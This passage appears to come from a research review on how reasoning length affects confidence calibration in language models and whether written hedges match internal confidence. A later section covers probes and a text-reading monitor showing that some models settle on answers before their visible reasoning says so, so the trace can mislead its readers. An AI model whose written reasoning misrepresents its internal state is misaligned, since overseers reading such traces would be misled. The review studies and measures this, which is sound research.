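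The clearest sign of harm comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of thinking. Raising the level from low to high increased ECE on these questions by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Because every answer in this group is wrong, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so the models stated more confidence in their wrong answers. But any increase in confidence looks harmful in a group chosen for its errors. If confidence in right answers rose by more, stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones better than before. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have shown whether this happened.

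### Confidence in a scientific claim

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) makes the strongest claim against long thinking. The researchers took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts label many of their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid these labels and had Gemini 2.5 Flash guess them with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They scored the labels from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident if its average guess was higher than the experts' average.

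The model's overconfidence rose from 6% with no thinking to 21.3% with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. A second test used 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. In that test, overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no thinking to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% with no thinking, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum budget. The early gain was ten statements out of 300, which could easily be chance. The fall from the peak was 28 statements, which is harder to attribute to chance.

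Whatever the size of the effect, Lacombe and colleagues measured errors in the model's answers, not how confident the model was in them. A model could be 99% sure that the experts labelled a statement "low confidence", and it would then answer "low" with high confidence. They show that Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated the scientific evidence more when it thought a little longer. That is a problem for anyone using it to summarise research, but it doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues.

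The researchers also gave the same model web search, which raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. They conclude that the model had needed evidence more than it had needed thinking time. However, the IPCC prints each label directly after the statement, so the model may simply have found the answers.

### Calibration Drift Under Reasoning

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest why long reasoning might cause overconfidence. They propose that a model picks an initial answer early in the trace, and that each later sentence is more likely to support that answer than to contradict it. This would make the reasoning more consistent and raise the model's confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. They predict that calibration first improves with more reasoning and then gets worse.

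Their experiment is too weak to test this. They wrote 47 trick questions and ran them three times under four prompts, which ranged from "Answer directly" to a request to explore several approaches and check the work. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small ordinary model, was tested with all four prompts. The prompts told models how to reason as well as how much. The researchers could score only 42% of all replies, and they acknowledge that uncertain replies may have been more likely to go unscored.

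The reported calibration errors are also impossible. By definition, ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and average accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} \ge \left|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{average accuracy}\,\right|$$

| Prompted reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 0.104 |
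| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 0.015 |

With no reasoning, ECE has to be at least 0.493, more than ten times the reported value. The overall gaps between confidence and accuracy are more reliable. By that measure, heavy reasoning halved the model's overconfidence, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Average confidence was between 95% and 99% under every prompt, so the improvement came almost entirely from higher accuracy.

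On factual recall, Yoon and colleagues found that answers stayed about as accurate throughout the trace, but confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If later reasoning only reinforced the first answer, confidence in wrong answers should have risen along with confidence in right ones. The idea of an early commitment therefore doesn't describe this result, though it may still be right for some questions.

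### Asking a model to review its own trace

A developer could let the model reason as it chooses and have it assess the reasoning afterwards. Mei and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Then, in a new session, it received the question, its reasoning and its answer, and gave a new confidence figure without changing the answer.

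In one example, a model is asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra. It reasons from rough dates in the artists' lives, answers 1961, and states 75% confidence. The correct year is 1969. When the model reviews its reasoning, it writes that the reasoning relies on biographical guesses instead of facts, and lowers its confidence to 20%.

Mei and colleagues tried three review prompts. A neutral prompt asked how likely the answer was to be right. A second asked the model to find flaws in the reasoning, and the harshest did the same but hid the original confidence figure. Averaged over the models, the neutral prompt slightly increased ECE, while the other two reduced it, most clearly on SimpleQA. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident.

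Prompting a model to look for flaws may lower its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. If the model is overconfident, this would reduce ECE even if the review found nothing useful. Subtracting 20 points from every stated confidence could have the same effect without a second run. A useful review has to lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones, and ECE doesn't measure this difference.

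The text under review also differed between models. For models whose reasoning is hidden, the researchers told the model to include a reasoning trace in its response. A trace written on request may leave out doubts that appeared in the hidden reasoning, so the results for these models are weak evidence of how well reviewing the raw trace would work.

### Why the results differ

The results could conflict because the first stretch of reasoning brings most of the benefit. Yoon and colleagues mostly compare long, exploratory reasoning with much less of it, whereas Mei and colleagues compare reasoning models that already think a lot with the same models thinking more. The difference between comparing two models and comparing settings of one model does not seem to explain the conflict, since Qwen3's results with thinking on and off agree with the comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models.

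Calibration may also depend on whether the model chooses the length of its reasoning. Calibration improved over the course of traces that the models ended themselves, but adding "Wait," to finished traces to make the model continue brought no reliable gain. This is the most direct test of imposed length in these studies, and it suggests that extra length often doesn't help, but not that it does harm. An effort setting controls length less strictly, since the model still decides when to stop on each question.

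The type of question is only a partial explanation. Mei and colleagues found that more thinking helped on graduate science and hurt on factual recall, which would make sense if a model can work out a derivation but can't reason its way to a date it never learned. But Yoon and colleagues found that calibration on factual recall improved over the course of the trace. Their questions were easier. Most models got roughly 45% to 80% of them right, compared with less than 40% on SimpleQA. Difficulty may therefore matter more than whether a question calls for knowledge or reasoning, but none of these experiments varied one while holding the other fixed.

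The wording of the confidence question is a more promising explanation, because Yoon and colleagues tested part of it. Asking for a bare number removed most of their reasoning models' ECE advantage on NonambigQA, and Mei and colleagues asked for a bare number throughout. Both studies could be right if thinking improves the ranking of answers but stated confidence stays too high. Researchers would need to vary the thinking level and the confidence format together, and report AUROC as well as ECE, to check this.

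A developer can correct poor calibration more easily than poor ranking, but a correction measured at one thinking level may not work at another.

### Stated confidence in more recent models

All the models in these experiments on thinking length date from 2025 or earlier. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested some newer ones, including Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking but didn't vary the length of the reasoning.

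On Humanity's Last Exam, thinking lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's ECE from 0.741 to 0.474 and its average confidence from 84.7% to 76.1%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy must have risen from about 11% to 29%, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement in ECE came from more correct answers and a third from lower confidence. This agrees with the earlier comparisons, but the model remained far too confident. Gemini 3 Flash was no better calibrated, with an average confidence of 88.8% and an ECE of 0.499.

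The researchers also tested whether models act on the confidence they state. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored 0. With confidence c, answering is worthwhile only if the expected score is at least zero:

$$c - (1-c)\lambda \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty reached 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. A model's decision to answer therefore doesn't show that it was confident enough to justify the risk.

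Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the score of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking rose from −0.610 to −0.033, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.517 to −0.169. The stated confidence thus contained useful information that the models had not used. But all ten scores were still below zero, so declining every question would have scored better than applying the rule to the stated confidence.

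## Comparing written doubt with token probabilities and repeated sampling

A model that writes "I'm not sure" partway through a trace may or may not be unsure at that step. If a model would give the same date for a battle every time, stating it without a hedge matches the model's certainty and writing "maybe" before it does not, whether or not the date is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls this match between wording and certainty "faithful uncertainty". On that definition, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again.

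To check whether a model's written doubt matches its confidence, researchers need to measure both how sure a piece of text sounds and how sure the model is. The model's confidence is harder to measure. Token probabilities and repeated sampling can give very different values for the same step, so how well a model appears to hedge depends partly on the method.

### Token probabilities over a whole trace

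Comparing hedges with token probabilities requires a confidence value for every part of the trace, and not only for the final answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, start from the k most likely tokens at each position i:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Here P_i(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely token. A higher score means more confidence. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others in the top k have very little, and their large negative logarithms raise the average. With k = 5, probabilities of 0.96 for one token and 0.01 for each of the other four give a score of 3.69, while five tokens at 0.2 each give 1.61.

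The formula fails if the probability is spread far beyond the top k. If a thousand tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.001 and the score would be 6.9, even though the model would be very uncertain about the next token. Such distributions are presumably rare in fluent text. A more common problem is that a model can be uncertain about the wording but not the claim. For example, it may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities when both lead to the same calculation.

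The simplest score for a whole trace is the average over its N tokens:

$$C_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i$$

Averaging confidence over a whole trace can hide a short passage where the reasoning went wrong. If a 20,000-token trace scores 12 throughout, except for 1,000 tokens that score 4, its average is 11.6, barely below that of a trace with no weak passage. Fu and colleagues therefore also average over a sliding window of one or two thousand tokens, and score the trace by its lowest window or by the lowest tenth of its windows. Their tail confidence score uses only the last 2,048 tokens. They describe confidence falling sharply around repeated tokens such as "wait", "however" and "think again", so at least some written hesitation coincides with uncertainty about the next token.

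They tested the scores by sampling 512 traces per question and taking a vote over the answers. Weighting each vote by average confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points from a plain majority vote, which agrees with Althoubi's finding that weighting votes helps little. Keeping only the tenth of traces with the highest tail confidence changed accuracy more, for better or worse. On HMMT 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9%, or about four problems, but lowered that of gpt-oss-120b from 92.9% to 88.9%. The main results don't include the same filter with average confidence, so they don't show how much of the gain came from measuring confidence at the end of the trace.

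### How uncertainty changes over a trace

Two traces can have the same average uncertainty even if it falls steadily in one and stays flat in the other. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* tests whether the way uncertainty changes over a trace helps predict correctness. At every token, the researchers computed three measures: entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token; and an estimate of how much p would change if the model's weights changed slightly. They computed each measure both for the next token and for the final answer the model would eventually give. For each of the six resulting curves, they recorded the average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope, and how closely the curve followed a straight line.

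A simple classifier then used these 30 features to predict correctness. Across five small models, it had an AUROC of 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A score that averages over the whole trace had an AUROC of 0.491 to 0.728. Shape helped most for Llama 3.1, raising AUROC from 0.491 to 0.783, but made no difference for Qwen3. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the classifier was no better than chance for one model and had an AUROC of 0.799 for another.

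Wrong traces were usually more uncertain throughout, and their uncertainty fell less steeply. The main exception was the weight-sensitivity measure for the final answer, which was lower in wrong traces. The researchers suggest that the training data strongly supported these wrong answers, as it can support a wrong date for a battle.

On GSM8K, the best AUROC after 300 tokens was 0.801, almost as high as with full traces. But 300 tokens may be most of an ordinary model's solution to a school arithmetic problem. Each model wrote only one trace per question, so the classifier may have been detecting hard questions instead of poor attempts.

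A rise in uncertainty can identify a particular step in the reasoning. In one example, Qwen3 was asked how much more likely an event with a 50% chance was than one with a 25% chance. It considered both the difference and the ratio, chose the ratio, and answered 200% where the answer key had 25%. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text at the sentence where it committed to the ratio. But the highest relative peaks in both this trace and a correct one came at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading, where there was nothing to doubt, so not every peak indicates doubt about the mathematics.

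In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict a reasoning trace's correctness from its sequence of token confidence scores alone, without the question or the text of the reasoning. They calculated the scores with the same formula as Fu and colleagues. For each of three benchmarks, they sampled 128 traces per question from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested the network on 300 questions not used in training.

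The scores separated right traces from wrong ones on all three benchmarks, and those near the end of a trace were generally more informative than earlier ones. So a trace contains evidence about correctness that doesn't depend on what its words mean. On ReClor, a harder multiple-choice test with plausible wrong options, the network did only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but considerably better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

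The gains in choosing answers were slight. Weighting votes by NeuralConf's scores improved on a plain majority vote by 0.3 to 0.7 points, or roughly one or two questions out of 300. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the highest tail confidence lowered accuracy on MMLU from 81.7% to 74.7%. That left about 13 traces for the vote, compared with about 51 in the experiments by Fu and colleagues.

Even at an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8, a model that avoids most of its errors by declining to answer may also withhold many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* simulates a model that is wrong 25% of the time and declines to answer when its confidence is low. At an AUROC of 0.71, reducing the errors to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85, the figure is still about 28%. The paper's case for faithful hedging is that the model could give those answers with a suitable warning instead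 of withholding them.

### The conditional faithfulness score

Researchers who study final answers usually measure the model's confidence by repeated sampling. The confidence C in a statement is the share of other sampled answers that don't contradict it. A second model rates the wording's decisiveness D from 0 to 1, reflecting how people interpret hedges. The match between wording and confidence is 1 − |D − C|. People take "probably" to mean about 0.69, so a statement with that word would match a sampled confidence of 0.7 almost perfectly.

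Averaging this match over all answers can flatter a model that is nearly always certain. Suppose a model has a confidence of 1 in 90 answers and 0.2 in the other ten, and words all 100 as plain facts. Its average match is 0.92, although it never warns the reader. The conditional faithfulness score, or cMFG, gives each level of confidence equal weight. It sorts answers into k bins by confidence, averages the match within each bin, and then averages the bins:

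$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\text{average of } 1-|D-C| \text{ in bin } j\right)$$

With one bin for each of the two groups in the example, the score is (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 if its confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so 0.5 is the natural baseline for a model that ignores its own uncertainty. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, current models tend to sound confident when they are not.

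A model that made every answer sound like a coin toss, with D = 0.5, would score 0.75, even though its wording would carry no information about its confidence. So although a score of 0.6 or 0.7 is better than constant certainty would get, it doesn't show that the model hedges more when it is less confident.

The score also assumes that models use hedges as people do. A model might use "perhaps" only when it is quite sure, and a reader who knew this could still learn from the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility in the answers of 13 models on 11 datasets. They calculated a model's average sampled confidence in the sentences containing each hedge, then checked how well that average described new sentences with the same hedge. On average, it was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from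 the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

For most models, the ranking of hedges was fairly consistent across datasets, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For these two models, the presence of a hedge is a steadier sign of uncertainty than the choice between "likely" and "perhaps". Liu and Cohan instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, so unprompted hedges might behave differently.

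### Scoring a trace step by step

A model's confidence changes over a long trace, and the steps of two runs on the same question rarely correspond one to one. In their study of reasoning models, Gani and colleagues therefore score each step separately. They split a trace at its blank lines, treat each paragraph as a step, and compare the step's wording with three estimates of the model's confidence.

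**Recurrent confidence** starts from the probabilities of the tokens in the step. It uses the model's activations to select the tokens most closely related to the previous step, and combines their probabilities into a local value q. It then blends that value with the confidence carried over from earlier steps:

$$p_i = 0.4\,q_i + 0.6\,p_{i-1}$$

Blending the previous confidence with the local value is meant to let doubt about one step affect the steps that build on it. But it also smooths out sudden doubt. If the previous confidence was 0.9 and the local value falls to 0.4, the new confidence is 0.7, so a hesitant remark that matched the local value exactly would count as a mismatch of 0.3.

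**Token confidence** uses the formula of Fu and colleagues with k = 5. The formula has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide the result by 8 and cap it at 1. They chose 8 after looking at the range of scores in early experiments. Because five probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the score can't fall below about 0.20, so it can never perfectly match a step that sounds completely unsure.

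**Sampling consistency** scores a step by giving the model the question and all earlier steps, then sampling ten continuations of up to 200 tokens. The confidence is the share of continuations that a small model classifies as consistent with the original step. Because this takes a lot of compute, the researchers score at most 20 steps per trace. Scoring up to 100 steps gave nearly the same overall results.

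Gemini 2.5 Flash rates how decisive each step sounds. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's (0.884) on short factual statements with hedges, and less strongly (0.629) on longer texts. Neither test used steps from reasoning traces, which often contain questions. The rating prompt gives a score of 0.011 to an example that asks "Are you open to changing your view?" Gemini might therefore rate a step such as "What if x is negative?" as extreme doubt when the reasoning model is only starting a check.

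The main experiments used two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Smaller comparisons used five others. The questions came from competition mathematics, SuperGPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about short stories), with roughly 750 to 1,000 from each.

### Where the estimates disagree

The table gives averages over the five datasets. Average decisiveness was 0.717 for the DeepSeek model and 0.628 for QwQ-32B.

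| Estimate | DeepSeek 8B: confidence | DeepSeek 8B: match | QwQ-32B: confidence | QwQ-32B: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent confidence | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| Token confidence | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

The match here is a modified version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows, so the 0.5 baseline doesn't apply. If a model's confidence varied evenly between 0.6 and 0.9 and the wording of every step conveyed 0.75 confidence, the match would be 0.925 even though the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence. The values in the table therefore can't show that these traces are more faithful than final answers with a cMFG of 0.6.

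Even the ranking of the two models depends on how confidence is estimated. The DeepSeek model's written doubt matches recurrent and token confidence better than QwQ-32B's does, but QwQ-32B is slightly better on sampling consistency. The direction of the mismatch varies too. Measured by recurrent confidence, models sounded less sure than they were in 65.4% of cases and more sure in 26.9%. Measured by sampling consistency, the figures were 46.4% and 44.7%.

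Some of these results depend on arbitrary choices of scale. Dividing the token scores by 9 instead of 8 would have lowered QwQ-32B's average token confidence from 0.694 to about 0.62, assuming few scores reached the cap. The model's written confidence would then have been slightly higher than its token confidence, on average, instead of lower.

Rank correlations are more useful to someone reading traces, because they show whether more decisive steps are also more certain, regardless of scale. For single steps, decisiveness correlated at 0.445 with token confidence, 0.210 with recurrent confidence and 0.163 with sampling consistency. Averaged over whole traces, the correlation was 0.631 with token confidence but only 0.104 with sampling consistency.

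Hesitant wording thus correlates moderately with uncertainty about the next tokens, but only weakly with whether the model would take the same step again. Gani and colleagues suggest that token confidence fits the wording best because it follows the surface form of the text. If so, part of the agreement may reflect style, since a tentative passage may have more ways to continue than a calculation. Noise may also partly explain the weak correlation with sampling, because each value comes from ten continuations and the judgements of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

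Sampling consistency can be high even when the answer is wrong, as one MuSR story shows. Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrongly answers "cockpit" after three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. The DeepSeek model takes 147 steps to reach the right answer, "passenger cabin", with a sampling confidence of 0.535. QwQ-32B's continuations agree because it keeps making the same simple inference. The DeepSeek model explores more possibilities, any of which might come out differently in another run.

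Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness of the Qwen2.5 model fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while its recurrent confidence barely changed, from 0.911 to 0.925. The score for how well the two match fell from 0.884 to 0.642. They conclude that the training made models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful. A model trained on another model's traces could pick up that model's "wait" and "hmm" as a style. But the ordinary model scored high because it sounded sure and had high confidence almost everywhere, which doesn't show that its few hedges were well placed. The fall in the score shows that average wording and average confidence moved apart, but not whether the new hedges follow changes in confidence from step to step.

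The study's evidence is therefore against taking a hedge as a direct reading of the model's confidence, though hedge counts can still predict errors.

### Asking models to voice uncertainty as they reason

Gani and colleagues also tried to improve the match by prompting. One prompt asked the model to express its confidence in the trace "based solely on your OWN perception". A stronger version added a system prompt telling the model that it was highly aware of its internal uncertainty. It also supplied 17 phrases with probabilities, from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07). The second prompt came from *MetaFaith*, where it had given the most consistent improvements for ordinary models.

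Both prompts mildly constrain the reasoning, since they affect how the model expresses itself but don't prescribe any steps. The table averages the results over the five datasets and, for the match, also over the three estimates of confidence.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B, no request | 49.9% | 0.717 | 0.738 |
| DeepSeek 8B, own perception | 52.5% | 0.712 | 0.739 |
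| DeepSeek 8B, own perception and phrase list | 55.4% | 0.744 | 0.735 |
| QwQ-32B, no request | 58.5% | 0.628 | 0.722 |
| QwQ-32B, own perception | 58.4% | 0.622 | 0.723 |
| QwQ-32B, own perception and phrase list | 59.1% | 0.622 | 0.726 |

Neither prompt noticeably improved the match for either model. The average wording hardly changed either, and the DeepSeek model sounded slightly more decisive with the phrase list than before. The prompts may therefore have altered the reasoning text too little to show what would happen if a model did hedge differently. A few added phrases would also have little effect on an average over a hundred steps. Gani and colleagues didn't report whether the prompted hedges better predicted wrong answers, which would matter most to a reader deciding whether to trust an answer.

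With the phrase list, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for the DeepSeek model and by less than a point for QwQ-32B. More than half of the DeepSeek model's gain came from competition mathematics, where its score rose from 62.8% to 77.2%. Without the prompts, many of its traces on those problems ended near the limit of about 20,000 tokens. If the prompts helped more runs finish, accuracy could have risen without any better judgement of uncertainty.

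In at least one case, asking the model to express its own perception of its confidence changed its reasoning as well as its wording. The MuSR question was where Mike would look for a special camera lens, which in the story is kept in the safe. Without the request, the DeepSeek model wrote 11 steps, assumed the lens was with the backdrops, and answered "storage area". With the request, it wrote 51 steps, treated the lens as separate from the backdrops, and answered "safe". A developer who adds such a request can therefore expect a different trace, and sometimes a different answer, even when the hedging is no more faithful.

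## Probes that show when a model has settled on its answer

A trace may keep comparing options after the model has, in effect, chosen one. Any doubt expressed after that would overstate the chance of the answer changing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of performative reasoning by trying to predict a model's final answer from unfinished traces. On easy questions, they could often predict it long before the text showed a preference. Routine hesitation on easy questions is therefore a poor sign of uncertainty, although the model may still be checking an answer that researchers can predict early.

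### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b. They used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam that mostly tests recall, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond. They cut each reasoning trace at many points and used three methods to predict which letter the model would eventually choose, whether or not it was right.

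The first method is an attention probe, which takes a weighted combination of the model's activations across all tokens so far and outputs a probability for each answer letter. The researchers trained it on traces with known final answers, cut at random points so that it would work at any length. Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU-Redux traces, the attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, while a probe that read one token at a time was right 31.9% of the time, not much better than guessing. If the researchers had tried only the simpler probe, they might have concluded that R1 did not settle on an answer early.

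In forced answering, the software ends the model's reasoning at the cut, writes the opening of an answer, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters. The model does extra computation to answer, so it may produce an answer it had not yet worked out. The forced answer is also the model's current answer, whereas the probe is trained to predict its final one. In two distilled versions of R1, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse predictors of the final answer in the second half of the trace, while the probe's predictions improved. Boppana and colleagues suggest that forced answers may depend too much on whatever the model is computing when the software interrupts it.

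The third method is a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads only the text. Its instructions are not to solve the question, to treat a discussion of an option as neutral, and to reply "N/A" unless the text leans towards one answer. These instructions discourage the monitor from using its own knowledge, but they also make it less likely to name an answer, whereas the probe always gives a most likely letter, even when its confidence is low. Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor may therefore come from the monitor's instructions.

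### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and comparing the average slopes:

$$\text{performativity} = \left|\,\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}\,\right|$$

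For example, suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 100% over the trace and the monitor's from 40% to 100%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, a difference of 0.45. The same calculation works for forced answering.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
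| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap almost disappears for R1 but falls by only about half for gpt-oss-120b. The probe, trained on MMLU-Redux, transferred poorly to GPQA-Diamond for gpt-oss-120b, with an average accuracy of 50.7%. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows a similar gap, so the probe's poor transfer doesn't explain the whole difference between the two models.

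This measure compares rates of improvement, so a constant lead doesn't affect it. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. R1's score of 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the text and the activations became more informative at about the same rate, but the activations could still have revealed more than the text.

The answers of larger models also became predictable sooner. On MMLU-Redux, the probe's average accuracy was 55.4% for the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73.4% for the one with 32 billion, and 88.0% for R1 itself. This may be because larger models already know more of the answers, but the models differ in more than size, since the smaller ones are Qwen models trained to reason like R1. Most of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter version also failed to learn.

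### Stopping the trace early

A developer who runs a model on their own hardware can stop it as soon as the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold, then use the probe's prediction as the answer. The table gives the results for a 95% threshold. They come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary published by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work.

| Result of stopping early | R1 on MMLU | gpt-oss-120b on MMLU | R1 on GPQA-Diamond | gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond |
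|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as a share of full reasoning | 96.7% | 94.9% | 100.8% | 98.2% |
| Tokens saved | 67.7% | 61.3% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

Stopping early cuts a lot of reasoning but slightly lowers accuracy, so some of the reasoning it removes may not be "performative". Suppose R1 gets 90 of 100 MMLU questions right with full reasoning. Keeping 96.7% of that accuracy means getting about 87 right, so errors rise from 10 to about 13. The probe may have misread the model's answer in some of the additional errors, and in others the model may have corrected itself in the text that the developer cut. Goodfire points out that continuing to reason while confident can make sense if only accuracy matters, and says it does not use "performative" to mean deceptive.

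### Backtracking and changes in confidence

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether expressions of doubt coincide with changes inside the model. They used Gemini to mark the steps in each trace that contain backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration of earlier reasoning. They classed 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces as high-confidence, meaning that the probe gave one answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

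The high-confidence traces had 0.020 such turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. For gpt-oss-120b the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Turning points were about half as common when the model seemed settled. This is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The comparison group also includes every trace in which the probe fell below 90% at least once, and some of those may not contain a large shift.

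At R1's rates, a trace of 50 steps would average 1 turning point if the model was confident throughout, and 2.25 if it was not. A single "wait" is consistent with either. Several turning points in a short trace are better evidence that the model was unsettled, though it may have been unsettled only because the question was hard.

A single sentence of visible reasoning is even weaker evidence of a model's confidence. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where the probability of the leading answer shifted by 20% from one step to the next, and checked whether turning points were more common in the following ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as at other times, but on GPQA-Diamond they were not. Turning points did not reliably predict a later shift on either dataset.

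The results for gpt-oss-120b are less clear. According to the main text, turning points seem to come before shifts. According to an appendix, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of windows without a shift, but the pattern was reversed on GPQA-Diamond. Changing the window or the minimum size of a shift also changed the results substantially. A reader who sees "let me reconsider" can't conclude that the model's confidence dropped at that sentence.

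Two of R1's traces show that the probe's confidence can reach 90% both when the remaining reasoning is empty repetition and when R1 later corrects a mistake. In the first, R1 is asked what the term "New World Order" meant. It writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in option B is above 90% before the reasoning starts and stays there. In the second, R1 has to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe reaches 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. At step 38, R1 considers how Python 3 differs, and both its text and the probe's prediction switch to another option.

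### When the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering after every sentence to find where an answer becomes stable. If p_i is the model's confidence in its forced answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The rise is usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b, but after 13 to 23% for a Gemma 4 model.

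Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. They may differ partly because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This removes many of the questions where performative reasoning should be most common.

Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favored an answer it later changed, and the probability it gave that answer averaged 0.69. Early confidence therefore isn't enough to identify a final decision. The researchers could tell a temporary guess from a final one only by comparing it with the answer at the end of the trace.

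After the boundary, the text still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking, but the answer stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call these steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. They tested this on AIME 2025 problems by altering numbers in the later text. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers, and in 72% when they changed half. The later text usually had little effect, but it could still change the answer if enough of it was wrong.

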